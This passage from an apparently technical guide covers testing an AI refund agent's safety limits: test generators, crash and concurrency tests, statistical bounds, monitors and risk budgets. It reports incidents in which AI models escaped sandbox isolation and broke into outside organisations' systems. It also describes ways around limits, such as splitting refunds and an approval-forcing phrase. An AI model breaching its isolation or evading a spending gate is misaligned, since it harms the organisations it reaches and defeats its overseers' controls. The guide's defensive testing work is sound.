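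Purely random proposals expose few faults. If a mistake in the code lets a 21st refund through, only a day with at least 21 otherwise valid refunds can reveal it. When each random proposal has a 10% chance of being valid, a sequence of 50 contains about five valid refunds and will almost never reach 21. Some sequences should therefore consist almost entirely of valid refunds, and others should stay close to the limits, with amounts such as $50.00 and $50.01.

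Amounts that no sensible person would request are also useful tests. A gate that checks only whether the amount is at most $50 will allow a refund of −$200, which the payment service might treat as a charge to the customer. If the shop also caps the day's total refunds, the −$200 makes room for another $200 of refunds. The gate should check that the amount is a whole number of cents from 1 to 5,000.

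The generator should also react to refusals, as a model would. After the gate refuses a $60 refund, the generator can repeat the request, spell the order number differently, or split it into two $30 refunds. The split passes unless the shop also limits the total refunded per order. When a sequence of proposals breaks a limit, the test program should remove proposals one by one until it has the shortest sequence that still breaks the limit. The shop then keeps that sequence as a permanent test.

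### Parallel requests and crashes

Random testing rarely triggers timing faults. If the gate updates the count one millisecond after reading it, two requests arriving at random moments within the same second overlap in only about 0.2% of attempts. A tester can make the overlap certain by pausing the first request between the read and the update, and sending the second during the pause.

For a few requests, the tester can try every order of events. If each request has three steps (read the count, decide, update the count), two requests can interleave in 20 ways, and a program can run them all. Eight requests can interleave in about 4 × 10¹⁷ ways, so the tester has to test a sample or prove that the three steps always run as a single step.

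To test crash recovery, the tester stops the controller after each step of recording and paying, restarts it, and checks the stand-in's record. There should be at most one payment for each approved refund, and each payment should have an intent record. Zhang tested Agent libOS this way at six points, with a separate ledger on the provider's side. In all six cases, the restarted system resent no requests and marked work with an unknown outcome as needing attention. The tests then restarted the system again to check that nothing further changed, which is worth copying because a recovery procedure can also crash.

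### Checking every state of a small gate

The generator only samples the possible proposals, but part of the shop's gate is small enough to check completely. The day's count has 21 possible values, from 0 to 20, and there are 10,001 possible amounts from $0.00 to $100.00. A computer can compare the gate's decision with the correct one for all 21 × 10,001 = 210,021 combinations. For larger amounts, a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas) can treat the amount as an unknown and search for any value above $50 that the gate would allow. If the solver proves that none exists, the proof covers every amount above $50.

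Such a proof applies only to the code, or the model of the code, that the tester gave the solver. Everything else remains an assumption, as with the enforceability proof.

Testers can also check their tests by deliberately breaking the controller. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on the complete Agent libOS and on versions with one part removed, and counted the effects that the runtime should have prevented. The comparison included a simple wrapper that passes the agent's tool calls straight through.

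| Version | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|
| Complete Agent libOS | 0 of 119 |
| Without isolation between processes' memory | 2 of 121 |
| Without narrowing of permissions for sub-processes | 1 of 120 |
| Without the approval check at the operation | 0 of 118 |
| Simple wrapper around the tools | 20 of 29 |

The task results clearly distinguish the wrapper from the complete system. But removing the approval check produced no unauthorised effects either, so nobody would notice from this count if a programmer deleted the check by mistake. Removing the check did make one of the 33 tasks fail its success test. The shop should remove each of its own checks in turn and confirm that at least one test fails each time.

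### Looking for a way around the gate

All these tests send proposals to the gate, so they can't establish that nothing reaches the payment service by another route, which the guarantee also requires. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what happens when people assume a boundary holds and it doesn't.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal security tests, models exploited weaknesses in the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments that had internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built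 the tests knew about.

In Anthropic's case, the prompt included a statement that the models had no internet access, but the statement itself did not block access. Similarly, approving an address did not limit what the agent could do there. Anyone who read the prompt and the test plan would have concluded that the environment was sealed.

Reading samples of the records would probably not have corrected this belief. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside connection from inside each environment could have exposed the mistake before the first run. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records, in which it later found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar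 severity.

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Before every evaluation, it now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation and to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own environment, under close supervision and without internet access. The shop can run a similar check each time the agent starts. A script in the agent's environment tries to reach the payment service without going through the gate, and the controller does not start if the attempt succeeds.

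A second limit outside the shop's software would help when the first one fails. If the payment service can cap the agent's account at $1,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than that from the account, even through a hidden route around the gate. A monitor for suspicious behaviour adds another layer, but only a probabilistic one. Anthropic ran its auto mode on the records of the three main incidents and found that it would have blocked two of them.

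The incidents also show that a worst-case guarantee can depend on the model. The proof assumes complete mediation, and a more capable model may find a bypass that earlier models and human testers missed. The shop should therefore search for bypasses again when it changes models, though it needn't repeat the proof.

### What zero failures can show

The remaining requirements are statistical, and the evidence for them often looks like Zhang's result of no unauthorised effects in 119. Suppose for a moment that these were 119 independent trials, each with the same probability p of a failure. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)¹¹⁹. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, we look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

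(1 − p)¹¹⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/119) ≈ 2.5%.

If the true failure rate were above 2.5%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would show no failures. For a large number of trials n, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first two rows also correspond to tests in Zhang's work. In three runs, a real model worked in a simulated customer portal, where it had to ignore a planted instruction and issue exactly one partial refund, with a restart partway through. All three runs succeeded, as did nine others on different kinds of work. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a failure rate of one in five.

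When a sample contains failures, the same reasoning gives a higher bound. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of the shop's refunds, chosen at random, and finds six wrong. The observed error rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.9%, so the sample supports the shop's target of 95% correct refunds. A sample of 60 with one wrong refund has a slightly lower error rate, 1.7%, but its upper bound is 7.7%, so it doesn't support the target.

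If the reviewer recognises only 70% of wrong refunds, the 3.9% bound applies only to the recognised ones, and the bound on all wrong refunds is about 5.6%. The larger sample then misses the target too.

### Why a built test set doesn't give a rate

Zhang's 119 effects don't meet the conditions for the 2.5% bound, and Zhang doesn't claim that they do. They came from 33 scripted tasks, and effects within one task share a script and setup. Counting tasks instead of effects would raise the bound to 8.7%. Even that would be too low, because a deterministic script gives the same result each time, so running it a thousand times adds no information about other cases.

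More importantly, the failure rate depends on which tasks the tester chose. A good tester picks unusual and dangerous situations, which is the right way to look for counterexamples. If the shop's tester adds 100 easy complaints, the failure rate falls, and if the tester adds 100 forged photographs, it rises, but neither change affects what will happen next month.

Test authors can also leave out a situation altogether. Anthropic says its tests before release didn't predict the incidents because none combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught them, and the company paused access to the model.

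To estimate a rate, the shop has to draw cases at random from actual use. Before launch, it can run the agent on last month's real complaints with a stand-in for the payment service, though the customers who made them can't answer the agent's follow-up questions. After launch, it can use the random audit sample. It should keep the built test set separate and list which cases passed and failed, without giving a percentage.

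### When a bound expires

A bound applies only to the system and conditions that produced the sample, so a bound measured on one model is not valid for the model that replaces it. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real situations, but nobody could have derived the second rate from the first. The newer models did better here, though the old bound would be just as invalid for a successor that did worse.

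An attacker who adapts also invalidates the bound, even if the system doesn't change, because the inputs no longer come from the distribution that was sampled. Suppose one complaint in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge approve anything. This causes a failure rate of 0.1%, which a random sample can measure correctly. Once a fraudster discovers the phrase and puts it in every complaint, the failure rate for those complaints is 100%.

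Neither change affects the claim that refunds through the gate stay within $1,000 a day, because that claim already covers the worst model and the worst complaints. The shop can therefore install a new model at once and rely on the refund limits while it collects a new sample. Meanwhile, it might also lower the daily limit from 20 refunds to five, which reduces its maximum loss to $250 a day.

### Testing one answer per question

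In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against setting the temperature to zero and testing each question once, which some teams do to make measurement easier. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompt was paraphrased, reordered or slightly garbled. Drawing many samples from many versions of a prompt also revealed dangerous answers that the single runs had missed.

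At a temperature of 1, the toy model from the beginning denies the refund request 1.9% of the time. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is to look up the order, so a test at that setting never shows a denial. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one denial at a temperature of 1, the tester has to run the request 157 times.

This argument is strongest for an agent that runs with sampling. If the shop could run its agent at a fixed setting with reproducible inference, each input would have only one answer to test, and the uncertainty would lie in the inputs. The tester would still need many versions of each complaint, because "the kettle came broken" may get a different answer from "kettle arrived with a crack". A drawback of fixed answers, as Joshi and colleagues point out, is that an attack that works once works every time.

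They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means identical outputs on every run, which they accept as valuable for debugging and some audits. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same. Semantic stability means the task's outcome stays the same even when the wording varies. The shop's statistical claims need distributional reproducibility, since a measured rate is useful only if the frequencies persist. Customers mostly care about semantic stability.

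### Which constraints make runs agree

The shop can measure semantic stability by giving the agent the same case many times and comparing the type of action, the order and the amount. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two independent runs agree is

Σ pᵢ².

For the toy model's four choices, agreement is 47% at a temperature of 1 and 76% at 0.5. Constraints can also raise agreement. If the controller removed "ask for clarification" and "deny the request", and the other two choices kept their relative probabilities, agreement at a temperature of 1 would rise to 63%. The model's judgement would be no better, and an agent that should have asked a question would no longer be able to.

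Real agents take many steps, so the effect of a constraint is hard to predict. Mandl and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Dhage measured it by running agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. The constraints were a fixed set of states with permitted transitions, a forced choice of tool, and output validation. On their own, these had mixed effects on whether runs agreed. When Dhage added a check that compared the agent's plan with a required format before any tool call, most configurations became fully reproducible. The effect on response time depended on the model.

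A likely explanation is that an early difference in the plan changes every later step, so a check on the final output comes too late to make the runs consistent. If so, that is a reason to have the refund agent fill in a short plan with fixed fields first. But the result comes from one experiment on particular tasks, and some configurations still varied.

### Learning a model of the agent

Sampling gives one failure rate for all cases. The tools ProbGuard and AgentGuard are designed to estimate the risk during a run, using a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour learned from observed runs. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state.

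Suppose the shop wants to prevent the agent from promising customers money in an email, which the gate can't recognise because it depends on the meaning of free text. The shop goes through old runs and counts what happened after the agent looked up an order. In 10% of cases the agent made such a promise next, in 70% it asked the customer for details, and in 20% the case ended properly. After asking for details, it returned to the order in 20% of cases and ended the case properly in the rest. Let x be the probability of an eventual promise after looking up the order, and y the probability after asking for details. Then

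x = 0.10 + 0.70y and y = 0.20x,

which gives x ≈ 11.6% and y ≈ 2.3%. A monitor could pass the case to staff whenever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

In this small model, every case goes through the order lookup, so a threshold of 5% would send every case to staff and a threshold of 12% would send none. To be useful, the model needs more detailed states, such as "order looked up, customer has mentioned compensation". But each detailed state occurs in fewer old runs, so its probabilities are less certain. Even if the agent never made a promise in 30 visits to a state, the true probability of a promise there could be almost 10%.

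The calculation also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past and that the agent still behaves as it did in the old runs. A new model or the monitor's interventions can change that behaviour. A reviewer also had to identify the promises in the old runs, so any errors in that review affect the learned probabilities.

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety in agents. They cite a study of household agents in which it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third. They also note that these monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their survey's nine main claims. A learned model can help the shop decide which cases to send to staff first, but it does not justify raising the $50 limit.

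### Budgets counted in risk

Chen treats each action as something to insure. The controller compares the action with a fixed safe alternative, such as preparing a draft for a person to approve, and calculates a price for the extra risk. It allows the action only if the remaining risk budget covers that price. Otherwise it takes the safe alternative, passes the case on or records a failure.

The ledger works like the one for model costs, and the same inputs always give the same decision. But the model-cost ledger reserves the most a call can cost, while this one uses an estimate with a safety margin for each risky action.

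Chen sets the margin by conformal prediction, a method that looks at how far earlier estimates were off and chooses a margin that would have covered nearly all of those errors. If the controller accepts a total chance α that any reserve in a series is too small, it can give action i a share αᵢ with

Σ αᵢ ≤ α.

When α is divided among the actions, the probability that at least one reserve is too small is at most α, even if the errors are related. If α = 5% is divided equally over 100 actions, each gets 0.05%, and the basic version of the method needs at least 1,999 earlier cases to produce a finite margin at that level. The guarantee is statistical and requires the new cases to resemble the earlier ones.

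Suppose the shop lets the agent issue $60 refunds under a $100 risk budget. For simplicity, the controller charges each refund's expected loss to the budget without adding a margin. If the shop estimates that 5% of these refunds are wrong, the controller charges 5% × $60 = $3 for each and allows 33 of them. If 20% are actually wrong, the expected loss is 33 × 20% × $60 = $396. The ledger still shows $99, and replaying every decision would give the same figure.

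Chen's rules also show why a risk budget can't replace a limit on the number of refunds. The rules treat payments up to a fixed cap as approved in advance and deduct nothing from the risk budget for them. If the shop set that cap at $50, the controller could allow a thousand $50 refunds, or $50,000, without reducing the budget. The limit of 20 a day has to come from a separate rule. The cap at least doesn't grow with the remaining budget, so an agent with a large risk budget can't have large refunds treated as small ones.

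In Chen's four test settings, which included customer-service refunds and a database, the budget needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so a shop can't copy a suitable budget from another kind of work. In a live database test at a low budget, three models caused no losses. But low budgets led to many refusals in all the settings, so the lack of losses may be due as much to refusals as to accurate prices.

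### The most the shop can lose and what it should expect

The refund limits cap the shop's loss at 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day. If the agent makes 20 refunds of the maximum size and 2% of them are wrong, the expected loss is

20 × $50 × 0.02 = $20 a day.

The shop needs both numbers. It can compare the $20 with the staff time the agent saves, and use the $1,000 to decide whether it could survive a day on which everything goes wrong. It could lose that $1,000 every day until someone notices the problem, so if it reviews its records only once a month, a hijacked agent could cost it $30,000.

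The expected loss is uncertain because it depends on the measured error rate. Six wrong refunds in a sample of 300 give an upper bound of 3.9% on that rate, which corresponds to an expected loss of $39 a day. Expected losses are averages, and few days match them. If errors are independent and occur at the measured rate of 2%, the shop loses nothing on 67% of days, $50 on 27%, and $100 or more on the remaining 6%.

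Errors that share a cause make bad days far more common. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a new trick or a faulty model update makes every refund wrong, and that on other days about 1% are wrong. The overall error rate is still about 2% and the expected loss about $20 a day, but the shop now loses the full $1,000 on three or four days a year. If errors were independent, all 20 refunds would practically never be wrong on the same day. An audit of a few quiet weeks could easily miss the bad days and so underestimate the average loss. The daily limit caps the loss on those days whether or not anyone foresaw them.

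### Stating a claim with its assumptions

"The refund agent is safe" can't be tested, because it specifies neither the bad event nor the conditions. A claim that someone else can check has this form:

*For [these actions, versions and dates], [this event] never happens, or happens at a rate of at most [this much] with [this] confidence, provided that [these assumptions] hold. The evidence is [these tests or this sample]. The claim lapses if [these things] change, and if it proves wrong, [this other limit] still applies.*

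The table fills in the form for the shop's two main claims.

| Part of the claim | Daily refund limit | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Event and limit | The agent never refunds more than $1,000 in a day | At most 3.9% of refunds go to customers who weren't owed one |
| Kind of guarantee | Worst-case, for every model output | Statistical, with 95% confidence |
| Scope | Gate program 3.4 with refund policy 12 | Refunds in September 2026, with the model, instructions and judge in use that month |
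| Assumptions | Every payment passes through the gate; the count is always current; the payment service pays each approved amount only once | The reviewer chose the cases at random and recognised every wrong refund; errors are independent |
| Evidence | Generator tests, every order of two parallel requests, crash tests, a check of all states, and a bypass test at each start | Six wrong refunds among 300 |
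| What ends the claim | New gate code, a new policy, or a new route to the payment service | A new model, new instructions, a new judge, different complaints, or an attacker who adapts |
| What still applies if it's wrong | The payment service's own cap on the agent's account | The daily refund limit |
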